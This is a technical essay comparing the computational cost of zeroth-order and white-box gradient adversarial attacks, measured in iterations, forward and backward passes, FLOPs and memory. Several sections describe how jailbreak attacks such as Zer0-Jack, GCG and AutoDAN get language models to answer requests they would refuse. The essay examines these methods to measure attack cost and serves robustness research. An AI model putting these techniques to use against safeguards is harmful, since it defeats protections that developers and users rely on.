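# Comparing the cost of zeroth-order and white-box gradient attacks on neural networks: iterations, forward passes and memory

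## How the two kinds of attack work and what each step uses

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for an input on which the network fails. In the most studied case, the attacker starts with a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and looks for a change, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers run such attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. A weak attack can miss failures that a stronger one would find, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows how much effort went into the attack.

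A white-box gradient attack needs the network's weights to compute a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's error grows as that pixel changes. A zeroth-order attack works without the weights by submitting inputs, reading the outputs, and either estimating the gradient from them or searching directly for a better input.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is small when the network favours the right label and large when it does not. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, state the attack as a constrained maximisation:

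maximise L(θ, x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits how far the attacker may move the input from the original. Under the common ℓ∞ constraint, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. This reverses the sign of the update but doesn't change the computation or memory each step needs.

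Training uses the same loss and changes something else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both activities into one expression:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack is the inner maximisation over the perturbation δ, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. An attacker therefore wants the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for each number in the input. Much recent work on zeroth-order methods concerns training instead. For example, *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) tests its estimators by fine-tuning language models, which applies the random changes to the weights.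 Savings found in that setting may not carry over to attacks, which change only the input.

### One projected-gradient step

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. (An attacker who raises the loss is climbing, but the name has stuck.) Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, set out a step line by line:

1. Forward pass: the current input xₜ goes through the layers from first to last, and the output gives the loss.
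2. Backward pass: backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to the input, and yields every entry of the gradient ∇L(xₜ) at once.
3. Update: the attacker adds a small multiple α of the gradient to the input.
4. Projection: if the new input lies outside the allowed region, the attacker moves it to the nearest point inside. Under an ℓ∞ constraint this means clipping each pixel.

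In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α ∇L(xₜ) )

Mądry and colleagues replace the gradient with its sign, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly α before clipping. In either version, the update and the projection are simple arithmetic on a vector the size of the input, and the forward and backward passes through the network account for nearly all of the computation. T steps take T forward and T backward passes. Checking for success adds one forward pass at the end, because each step's forward pass already gives the network's output on the previous step's result.

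Hou and colleagues estimate that an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image once. This estimate assumes that a backward pass takes the same compute as a forward pass, as do the estimates in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass.

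### One zeroth-order step

Without the weights there is no backward pass, and the attacker has to find out which way the loss rises by trying. The two-point estimator does it like this:

g = [ L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ] / (2h) · u

Here u is a random direction, a vector with as many entries as the input, each usually drawn from a normal distribution. The small positive number h sets how far to move along u. The fraction is a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the input moves through x in the direction u. Multiplying this slope by u gives a vector that points along u if the loss rises in that direction and against u if it falls. The step takes two forward passes because the network has to process both x + hu and x − hu.

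In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) average this estimate over many random directions, then use the sign of the average in the same projected update as before. In *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe most zeroth-order methods as gradient methods with an estimate in place of the gradient.

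Many attacks use a one-sided version, given for example in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which replaces L(x − hu) with L(x) and divides by h. All directions share the one evaluation at x, so m directions need m + 1 forward passes, compared with 2m for the symmetric form. Published query counts do not always match the formula. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-sided estimator with m directions but reports one query per step, although the formula requires m + 1.

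Choosing h involves a compromise. If h is large, the estimate gives the slope of a chord across a curved surface rather than the slope at x. If h is very small, the two losses are nearly equal and, as Liu and colleagues warn, noise in the system can swamp the difference. A service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals might return identical values at both points, making the estimate zero. For any fixed h, the average of the estimates is the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the loss, so some bias remains. Ma and Huang show how to remove it with up to four evaluations per estimate. They also construct an unbiased estimator that needs only one evaluation, but its variance can be infinite, which makes it useless for an attack. Neither tuning h nor removing the bias fixes the larger source of error. A random direction in a space of many thousand dimensions is nearly at right angles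 to the gradient, so attackers average over many directions.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the input has two numbers and the loss is L(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂. The attacker starts from the input (2, 1), where the loss is 7, and may change each number by at most 0.25.

The gradient is (2x₁, 3), which equals (4, 3) at this point. A white-box attacker computes it with one forward and one backward pass. Using the sign version of the update with α = 0.1, the attacker moves to (2.1, 1.1), which raises the loss to 7.71. A third such step would reach (2.3, 1.3), outside the allowed region, and the projection would bring it back to (2.25, 1.25).

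Now take away the weights. To keep the numbers simple, let a coin toss set each entry of u to +1 or −1, and let h = 0.1. Say the tosses give u = (1, −1). The two forward passes return

L(2.1, 0.9) = 7.11 and L(1.9, 1.1) = 6.91

so the slope is 0.20 / 0.2 = 1, and the estimate is g = (1, −1). The slope is exactly right: the true gradient has an inner product of 4 − 3 = 1 with this direction. As a gradient, though, the estimate is poor. Its second entry has the wrong sign, and a sign step along it leads to (2.1, 0.9), where the loss is 7.11. The attacker has gained 0.11 for two forward passes, against 0.71 for a forward and a backward pass. (The one-sided formula would have given a slope of 1.1, the extra tenth coming from the curvature of x₁². On real problems the difference seldom matters much, and Liu and colleagues report similar overall errors for the two forms.)

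If the coin tosses had given u = (1, 1), the losses would have been 7.71 and 6.31, the slope 7 and the estimate (7, 7). This estimate has the wrong length, but both its signs are correct, so the sign step would have matched the white-box one. Averaging the estimates (1, −1) and (7, 7) gives the exact gradient, (4, 3), for four forward passes. This exact match is luck, because the tosses could just as well have produced the same direction twice. Over many draws, the average converges to the gradient in this example.

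An attacker seldom needs an accurate estimate of the full gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20 per cent of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about three in five signs were correct. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of images.

### What a zeroth-order attacker gets to see

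The estimator assumes that the attacker can compute a loss, which depends on what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker computes the loss from class probabilities or similar scores. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only the label the model chose. A random-search attack proposes a change, runs the model once, and keeps the change if the result is better, without estimating a gradient.

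*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example of random search. Each iteration recolours a randomly placed square of pixels, uses one forward pass to test the new image, and keeps it if the attacker's objective improves. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often noise, and takes random steps towards the original image, rejecting any step that would make the model classify the image correctly.

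An attack can belong to more than one of these categories, because "score-based" and "label-only" describe the information available to the attacker, while "random search" describes how the attacker uses it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, lists both gradient estimation and random search under each kind of feedback. Some authors, including Javeri and colleagues, use "zeroth-order" only for gradient estimation. The wider sense, which covers every attack that works from outputs alone, suits this comparison better because all of these attacks can be measured by the forward passes they use.

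Ilyas and colleagues' work on limited queries shows how much the feedback matters. They attacked the same ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, under three levels of access, each time trying to make it output a randomly chosen wrong label.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
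| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The label-only figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000, but that difference doesn't explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. Most of the gap arises because the label-only attack can't see the network's scores. It has to estimate a substitute by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging how highly the target label ranks. Each value of the loss therefore takes many forward passes, and a gradient estimate needs many such values.

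### Two questions that cost comparisons mix

Comparing a gradient attack with a zeroth-order attack can show which is the better optimiser when both can be run, or what resources an attacker needs without access to the weights, but the same experiment rarely shows both.

The question of which method is the better optimiser arises for people who hold the weights, such as a developer testing a model before release. They can choose either method, and passes of either kind come out of the same computing budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the Square Attack, which uses random search, could beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, although one would expect the gradient to win because a single backward pass computes what random directions only approximate. They point to gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient uninformative without making the model more robust. Mądry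 and colleagues conjecture that no other attack will do much better than theirs, but only among attacks that rely on gradients, which random search does not. Brendel and colleagues likewise found perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient attacks. On the ResNet-50 network, the Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the gradient attack DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for that of Carlini and Wagner. That score measures only the size of the perturbation, not how much computation each attack needed.

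An attacker without the weights cannot run a backward pass through the target. The alternatives to a given zeroth-order attack are therefore other zeroth-order attacks, or a substitute model on which the attacker can compute gradients in the hope that the resulting attack also works on the target. Substitutes save queries, but Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the usual counts leave out the training of the substitute. The price of a query depends on where the model runs. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues priced a million queries to one commercial image classifier at 2,400 dollars. Suya and colleagues describe a model that sits encrypted on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker cannot read the weights but can make unlimited queries, using only time and electricity.

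### The resources to count

Passes are the most direct measure of the computation an attack uses, and comparing attacks with unequal numbers of passes distorts the results. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, responded to the complaint that new attacks had outperformed old ones in tests with different numbers of forward and backward passes. Most writers on black-box attacks use "query" to mean one request to the model, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count each forward or backward pass as a query, so one projected-gradient step uses two.

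Target calls count the responses that the attacked model generates, regardless of how much computation each one takes. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) measure the amount of arithmetic, which puts passes through networks of different sizes on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because they do not depend on the hardware. Time measures how long the attacker waits. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks that run on local models by time instead of iterations, because an attack with faster iterations can run more of them in the same time. Memory, usually reported as peak use on the accelerator, determines whether an attack fits on a given machine. The gradient attack tends to need more memory because backpropagation uses intermediate results from the forward pass.

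## Why the number of iterations is not a common unit

In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) compare a zeroth-order attack with a white-box gradient attack on MiniGPT-4, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Both attacks alter an image until the model answers a request that it would normally refuse. The zeroth-order attack needs 55 iterations on average and the white-box attack 40 to 50, which they call comparable. Judging by iterations alone, an attacker loses almost nothing by giving up the gradient.

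An iteration is one update, as defined by the attack's designers, and it can contain any number of passes through the network. If each random direction takes two forward passes, an attacker limited to 1,000 forward passes could make 500 updates using one direction each, or 10 updates that each average 50 directions. In the MiniGPT-4 comparison, an iteration of the white-box attack has one forward and one backward pass, while an iteration of Zer0-Jack has either 2 or 98 forward passes, depending on how one reads the paper.

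### Two readings of 55 iterations

Zer0-Jack uses the two-point estimator on one part of the image at a time. It divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The attacker estimates the gradient for the first patch from one random direction, leaving the other patches unchanged, and updates that patch immediately. The attacker then does the same for each remaining patch in turn, starting from the image as altered so far. Chen and colleagues chose this design to reduce the error of the estimate, because each random direction covers only about 2 per cent of the image.

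In the pseudocode, an inner loop updates each of the 49 patches in turn, and an outer loop repeats this sweep. Each patch update takes 2 forward passes, so a sweep takes 98.

| Meaning of "iteration" | Forward passes per iteration | Forward passes in 55 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| One patch update | 2 | 110 |
| One sweep over all patches | 98 | 5,390 |

The white-box attack makes 80 to 100 passes in its 40 to 50 iterations, and half of those passes are backward. Zer0-Jack makes a similar number of passes if one of its iterations is a patch update, but 54 to 67 times as many if an iteration is a sweep.

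Some of the wording in *Zer0-Jack* suggests that an iteration is one patch update. The paper describes the attacker as perturbing a single patch "at one iteration", and the pseudocode calls the number of sweeps the "updating epoch". Chen, the first author, also describes the method in a web summary as updating one small patch per step.

Other considerations favour the sweep. With only 55 patch updates, 43 of the 49 patches would change once and the other six twice. Each change would depend on a single random direction in the patch's 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). It would be remarkable if so little searching could make a model with seven billion parameters comply about as quickly as exact gradients can. Chen and colleagues also write that they used "the same step" for Zer0-Jack and, where possible, for the attacks they compared it with. They may mean the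 same step size, but if they mean the same number of steps, the sweep is the more natural unit, because each step of the white-box attack changes the whole image.

The paper does not settle which reading of its 55 iterations is correct. It links to public code, so counting the forward passes in one run would answer the question. Until someone publishes that count, the iteration figures can't support a claim that the two attacks are equally efficient. On one set of 100 harmful requests, Zer0-Jack succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the white-box attack 93 per cent. These rates show that both attacks work, but they don't measure how much computation either needed.

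### How the ambiguity affects other comparisons

Chen and colleagues attribute a substantial improvement in performance to the patches, and they test the effect by varying the patch size. For a patch that is p pixels wide and divides the image evenly, a sweep takes 2 × (224/p)² forward passes. That is 2 passes for a patch as large as the image and 98 for patches of 32 pixels. If an iteration is a sweep, a run with 32-pixel patches uses 49 times as many passes as a run with the full-image patch and the same number of iterations, so some or all of the improvement may come from the additional computation.

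A fairer test would also let the whole-image attack use 98 passes, either to average 49 random directions before each update or to make 49 separate updates. If an iteration is a single patch update, this correction is unnecessary because every patch size uses 2 passes per iteration.

The same difficulty affects a test of image size. Chen and colleagues kept the patches at 32 pixels, attacked images 224, 256 and 448 pixels wide, and found that size made little difference to the success rate. A sweep over these images takes 98, 128 and 392 passes respectively. If every run had the same number of sweeps, the largest images received four times as many passes as the smallest, which may have hidden how much harder they were to attack. The result would be much stronger if every run had the same number of patch updates, because the attack would then have worked nearly as well on the largest images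 with only a quarter as many updates per patch.

The paper also plots iteration counts for several other attacks on the same axis, although the attacks use different kinds of update and different rules for when to stop counting. AutoDAN, which takes 100 to 120 iterations, is a genetic algorithm that breeds and tests a population of candidate texts in each iteration. Another attack, which optimises an image on a substitute model, is plotted at more than 200 steps, but that is its default setting, whereas the 55 for Zer0-Jack is the average number it needed to succeed.

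### A gradient attack made mostly of forward passes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, appears in the same chart with about 100 iterations. It searches for a short piece of text to add to a request, and researchers class it as a white-box gradient attack. GCG uses the gradient to list promising substitutions for tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then tries some of them. It works this way because an attacker cannot move a token a small distance along a gradient, as one can with a pixel.

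Ehghaghi and colleagues set out the cost of one such step. A backward pass identifies the 256 most promising substitutions at each position in the added text. The attacker samples 128 candidates from these, runs each through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Counting the cost of a forward pass as 1, the optimisation in one step costs

128 + 3 = 131

The 3 is the weight for the gradient. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a backward pass as twice the compute of a forward pass, then increase that by half to cover ranking tokens. On these figures, the gradient accounts for 3/131 of the optimisation compute, or 2.3 per cent. The formula doesn't separately list the forward pass needed before the backward pass, and including it would raise the total to 132. The full step takes more compute than this, because the model then generates a response and a second model judges whether the attack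 has succeeded.

The exact weight hardly matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried weights of 2 and 4, and report that the compute for the full step changed by about 1 per cent for large models and 5 per cent for a model with half a billion parameters. The 1 per cent figure agrees with the formula, which gives 1/131, or 0.8 per cent. The 5 per cent figure does not, and counting generation and judging can't explain it, because they would only make the change a smaller share of the total. Even with a 5 per cent change, the 128 candidates would still use the most compute.

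GCG is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights, but its computation looks more like the random search of the Square Attack. GCG uses the gradient to propose better substitutions and forward passes to choose among them.

The attacker can change the number of candidates per step. Raising it from 128 to 256 nearly doubles the optimisation compute per step, from 131 to 259. The number of iterations would probably fall, since the best of 256 candidates is usually better than the best of 128. A paper that reported only iterations would therefore make the attack look more efficient without showing the extra compute in each step.

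With 128 candidates per step, the 100 or so GCG iterations in the Zer0-Jack chart would take as much compute as 13,100 forward passes. That is about 2.4 times as many passes as Zer0-Jack makes if one of its iterations is a sweep, and about 119 times as many if it is a patch update. The ratio of the iteration counts is 1.8. These figures are rough because the GCG runs in the chart may have used a different number of candidates, and a pass over text alone may not take the same compute as a pass over text and an image.

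Ehghaghi and colleagues allow each of three attacks up to ten steps, but a step also differs between these attacks. In the first, a step wraps the request in a ready-made template and asks the model for one response. The second adds a call to another language model, which rewrites the request based on the previous response. After ten steps, the template attack has tried ten inputs, while the third attack, GCG, has tested 1,280 candidates and computed ten gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore convert steps into floating-point operations.

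### How AttackBench counts passes

The same problem arises among gradient attacks on image classifiers. *AttackBench* (AAAI 2025) limits the number of forward and backward passes because limiting iterations would not make a comparison fair. Some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Others restart from several random points or search for good settings as they run, which can add passes without increasing the reported number of iterations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the benchmark, describes this as an unfair advantage for attacks that consume more resources.

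To count passes without rewriting the attacks, the benchmark places the classifier inside a wrapper. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the classifier, and the wrapper adds one to a counter for every forward or backward pass. It keeps a separate count for each image, so some images in a batch can reach the limit before others.

Stopping an attack partway is harder than counting its passes, because many programs would crash if the model stopped returning outputs. According to the extended version of *AttackBench*, after the limit the wrapper returns the correct label for a forward pass, as if the attack had failed, and a gradient of zero for a backward pass, so the program can run to its end without making further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial image found within the limit, since many attack programs return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

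The limit is 2,000 propagations per image, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one. This allows about 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, a common budget in earlier papers. The Carlini and Wagner attack usually defaults to 10,000 steps and is run several times to tune one setting, so the designers scaled the attack down to fit both the tuning and the attack itself within the 2,000 propagations.

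Other attacks, such as projected gradient descent, look for any adversarial image within a given distance ε of the original, whereas the benchmark measures the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds. The benchmark therefore runs these attacks at ten values of ε in turn. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper bound, then bisects the interval between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200.

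The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The targets are five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and four trained on ImageNet. The paper and the AttackBench project site both give a total of 815 experiments, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 650, with 510 from running all 102 implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models and 140 from running 35 implementations on the four ImageNet models. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results for individual attacks, which are the ones that matter here. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since released *AttackBenchLib*, an installable version of the framework that records passes and running time.

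### How AttackBench scores an attack

For each attack, the benchmark plots the share of images that the model still classifies correctly as ε grows. A strong attack makes this curve fall quickly, leaving a small area beneath it. The designers compare that area with the area for a composite attack, which takes for each image the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. The score, which they call optimality, is

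optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Here A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the composite. B is the model's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the smallest ε at which the composite makes the model misclassify every image. An attack that matches the composite scores 100 per cent, and one that never succeeds at any ε up to that value scores zero.

Suppose a model classifies every unaltered image correctly and the composite succeeds on all of them by ε = 2, so B is 2. If the composite leaves an area of 0.5 and an attack leaves 0.8, the attack scores (2 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.5), or 80 per cent. The benchmark averages these scores over the models for each dataset.

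### What the pass counts reveal

The table below shows results for CIFAR-10. Each pair of rows uses one kind of limit on the change to the image. Besides ℓ∞, the limits are ℓ1, which restricts the sum of all changes, and ℓ2, which restricts the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. ART, Foolbox and AdvLib are software libraries.

| Attack and code | Limit | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (s) | Optimality |
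|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1, original | ℓ1 | 775 | 755 | 892.4 | 90.9% |
| APGD, ART | ℓ1 | 822 | 354 | 456.9 | 25.6% |
| EAD, Foolbox | ℓ1 | 923 | 923 | 276.7 | 70.0% |
| EAD, ART | ℓ1 | 334 | 1,665 | 295.7 | 53.3% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | ℓ2 | 256 | 255 | 21.2 | 40.6% |
| DeepFool, ART | ℓ2 | 269 | 1,341 | 317.8 | 32.3% |
| PGD, AdvLib | ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 | 93.2% |
| BIM, Foolbox | ℓ∞ | 999 | 989 | 692.3 | 94.6% |

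APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scores 90.9 per cent under the ℓ1 limit with the original code but about 26 per cent with ART. The benchmark's designers inspected the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points at each value of ε, while the original starts from one. If each start used the full 200 passes, ART would use 1,000 at each value of ε, and the budget would run out after two values instead of ten. The attack might then succeed at a large ε without trying a smaller one. If the limit were on iterations per start, the five starts would give ART five times the passes and would probably make it look stronger.

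Restarts are unlikely to explain the entire drop. The score of 90.9 per cent is for a variant of APGD adapted to the ℓ1 limit, while the ART score is for the general version. On two of the CIFAR-10 models, the adapted variant scored about 3 and 16 points higher than the general version from AdvLib or the original code, so this difference could account for part of the gap. ART's version also used 1,176 passes in all, well below the limit, so it cannot have used up the budget on every image. Cinà and colleagues mention that implementations of the same attack also differ because of the choice of loss function.

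Some code also spends more backward passes than the mathematics requires. Many attacks need the gradient of the difference between two of the classifier's scores, say f₁ for the correct label and f₂ for a wrong one. Because

∇(f₁ − f₂) = ∇f₁ − ∇f₂

a program can subtract the scores first and run one backward pass, or run a backward pass for each score and subtract the gradients. The result is the same. The designers found the wasteful version in code for the Carlini and Wagner attack and for FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point at which the label changes.

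The table shows larger gaps of this kind. The two versions of DeepFool make similar numbers of forward passes, but ART's makes about five backward passes for each forward pass, takes 15 times as long and gets a lower score. If an iteration has one forward pass, counting iterations would make the two look almost equal. In ART's version of EAD, an attack that favours changes to few pixels, the extra backward passes use up the budget. It stops after 334 forward passes, compared with 923 for Foolbox's version, and scores 17 points lower.

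Other attacks have the opposite imbalance. VFGA, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, used 388 forward passes and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10. Like GCG, it counts as gradient-based although nearly all of its passes are forward.

Attacks with equal pass counts can have different running times. PGD in AdvLib and BIM in Foolbox take similar steps, and they made almost the same number of passes with similar scores, but one took 282 seconds and the other 692. These times come from a shared computing cluster, where other users' work could have affected them, but there is also a large difference on ImageNet. There, BIM in Foolbox took 1,294 seconds under the ℓ∞ limit and APGD in AdvLib took 334, each with 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes.

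A likely reason is how the libraries handle batches. As the search for the smallest ε proceeds, different images need different values of ε, and AdvLib is the only library tested that allows them within one batch. Other libraries may have to process the images in smaller groups, which usually uses the hardware less efficiently.

The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks on image models and leaves black-box attacks to future work, but its limit would be easy to apply to Zer0-Jack. A budget of 2,000 forward passes would allow 1,000 patch updates or about 20 complete sweeps. The reported 55 iterations would fit easily if they are patch updates, but would need 2.7 times the limit if they are sweeps.

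Comparing a zeroth-order attack with a white-box one would still depend on whether a forward and a backward pass are counted equally. Counted that way, EAD in ART used 1,999 passes and PGD in AdvLib used 1,990. But five-sixths of EAD's passes were backward, compared with half of PGD's, so if a backward pass takes more computation than a forward pass, EAD did more computation than PGD.

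## What a backward pass costs in forward passes

Whether EAD in ART did more computation than PGD in AdvLib depends on the backward-to-forward ratio, r, which is the cost of one backward pass divided by the cost of one forward pass. Once r is known, any mixture of passes converts to forward-pass equivalents:

forward passes + r × backward passes

If r is 1, the two attacks take almost the same compute, with EAD needing the equivalent of 1,999 forward passes and PGD 1,990. If r is 2, EAD needs 3,664 and PGD 2,980, so EAD takes 23 per cent more. Published comparisons use both values of r, and each is right for some programs. For training a network, r is about 2, but for an attack on the input it can be about 1 if the program skips the work that only training needs.

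### Three products of equal size

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Take a linear layer that turns n numbers, a, into m numbers, z, using an m × n matrix W:

z = Wa

The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2mn FLOPs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same rule of two FLOPs per weight for many common layers.

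On the way back, backpropagation arrives at this layer with δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Two more products follow:

- gradient for the layer's input: Wᵀδ
- gradient for the layer's weights: δaᵀ

The product Wᵀδ uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it also takes 2mn operations. Backpropagation needs it to reach the earlier layers. The product δaᵀ multiplies every entry of δ by every entry of a, and the program adds the result to a running total over all the tokens or images in the batch. This takes another 2mn operations, which only training needs, because only training changes W.

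For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in language models with about eight billion parameters, W has 16.8 million entries. The costs for one token, in millions of FLOPs, are:

| Product | Training | Attack on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Gradient for the layer's input | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Gradient for the weights | 33.6 | – |
| Total | 100.7 | 67.1 |
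| r | 2 | 1 |

The usual reference for the training figure is Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* (Hobbhahn and Sevilla, 2021), which derives it in this way and finds that activation functions and the loss add very little. The first layer is an exception, with a ratio of 1, because training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the input data. An attacker needs that gradient but no weight gradients.

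This can make r for an attack differ from r for training on the same network. One of Hobbhahn and Sevilla's test networks takes 224 × 224 colour images and has nearly all its weights in the first layer, so its r for training is close to 1 for large batches. An attack on that network also has an r of 1 if the program skips the weight gradients. If the program computes them, r rises to 2, because the first layer then needs both products.

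Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that a backward pass in training takes 1 to 3 times as much compute as a forward pass. The ratio reaches 3 with very small batches, where updating the weights takes as much compute as a forward pass. An attack doesn't update the weights, so that case doesn't arise. They checked their derivation with a profiler, and the results broadly agreed, but the profiler miscounted some operations and they don't rule out a mistake.

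Attack code sometimes computes weight gradients it does not use. In PyTorch, a network's weights require gradients by default, so an ordinary backward call computes them unless the attacker marks the weights as fixed or requests only the gradient with respect to the input. An operation counter can show whether they were computed. In a blog post, *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, one model's forward pass takes 28.76 billion FLOPs, and PyTorch's own counter gives about three times as many for a forward and a backward pass together. If an attack skips the weight gradients, the two passes together should take about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass alone. Another tool in the post reports the same forward pass as 14.38 billion multiply-adds, each worth two FLOPs, so mixing counts from the two tools makes the ratio wrong by a factor of two.

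### Why the dimension of the input drops out

A much older theorem covers any function that a program builds from additions and multiplications. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved it in 1983, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for polynomials as

S(∇f) ≤ 5 · S(f)

where S is the smallest number of operations that will do the job. The function may have three inputs or three million, and the factor is still five.

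The factor of five comes from a single multiplication, c = ab. Once backpropagation has found g, the gradient with respect to c, it adds g·b to the gradient for a and g·a to the gradient for b. That is two multiplications and two additions, plus the original multiplication. Since the five includes the forward computation, it corresponds to an r of at most 4. A linear layer has a lower r because half of its forward operations are additions, which pass the gradient back unchanged. Each weight takes two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so r is 2. Holding the weights fixed removes two of those four.

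The result is now known as the cheap gradient principle, and the standard reference is Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther's 2008 book on automatic differentiation. The classical version does not quite cover modern networks, because functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a kink where no derivative exists. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that backpropagation, as libraries run it on such functions, still takes at most a constant multiple of the forward computation. The constant depends on the operation whose derivative takes the most computation relative to the operation itself, not on the number of inputs.

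Other ways of getting a full gradient lack this property. Forward-mode differentiation computes derivatives during the forward pass, and Bolte and colleagues' bound on its computation grows with the number of inputs. Finite differences need n + 1 evaluations for n inputs, a contrast that Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) draw in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, finite differences need 150,529 forward passes, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass.

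The theorem limits the amount of arithmetic, but running time can increase by a different factor. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) timed networks of up to 100 layers and found that computing the loss and its gradient mostly took four to five times as long as computing the loss alone. Counting products for training gives a ratio of three. In a test in *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms*, by Shukla and Shin (2023), backpropagation needed only 6 per cent more arithmetic than a forward-mode method but took 1.8 times as long on a GPU and 2.6 times as long on a CPU. A ratio of running times is therefore a poor substitute for r measured in FLOPs.

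### The values in published comparisons

AttackBench counts forward and backward passes equally, which implies an r of 1. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compare attacks by total FLOPs and count a backward pass as twice a forward pass. They cite Hobbhahn for this ratio, and Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Hobbhahn and Sevilla for it. The ratio describes training, but both groups apply it to GCG, which leaves the weights fixed.

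The right value depends on what the program does, including whether it uses activation checkpointing. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which takes up to one extra forward pass.

| Program | r when activations are stored | r with full recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the input, weight gradients off | 1 | 2 |
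| Attack on the input, weight gradients on | 2 | 3 |
| Training all the weights | 2 | 3 |

Counting a backward pass as two forward passes is therefore correct for an attack that recomputes its activations or computes weight gradients it doesn't need. It overestimates the computation for an attack that skips weight gradients and has enough memory to store its activations.

AttackBench's wrapper can't detect whether a program computes weight gradients. If one projected-gradient program computes them and another doesn't, the first does 1.5 times as much arithmetic for the same number of counted passes. Even that would not fully explain why the running times of BIM in Foolbox and PGD in AdvLib differ by a factor of about 2.5.

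The choice of r matters most for attacks that spend much of their compute on gradients. One projected-gradient step takes as much compute as two forward passes if r is 1 and three if r is 2. With the same compute, a zeroth-order attacker using the two-point estimator can try one random direction if r is 1 and one and a half if r is 2. Using 2 when the correct value is 1 therefore overstates the compute for each white-box gradient step by 50 per cent.

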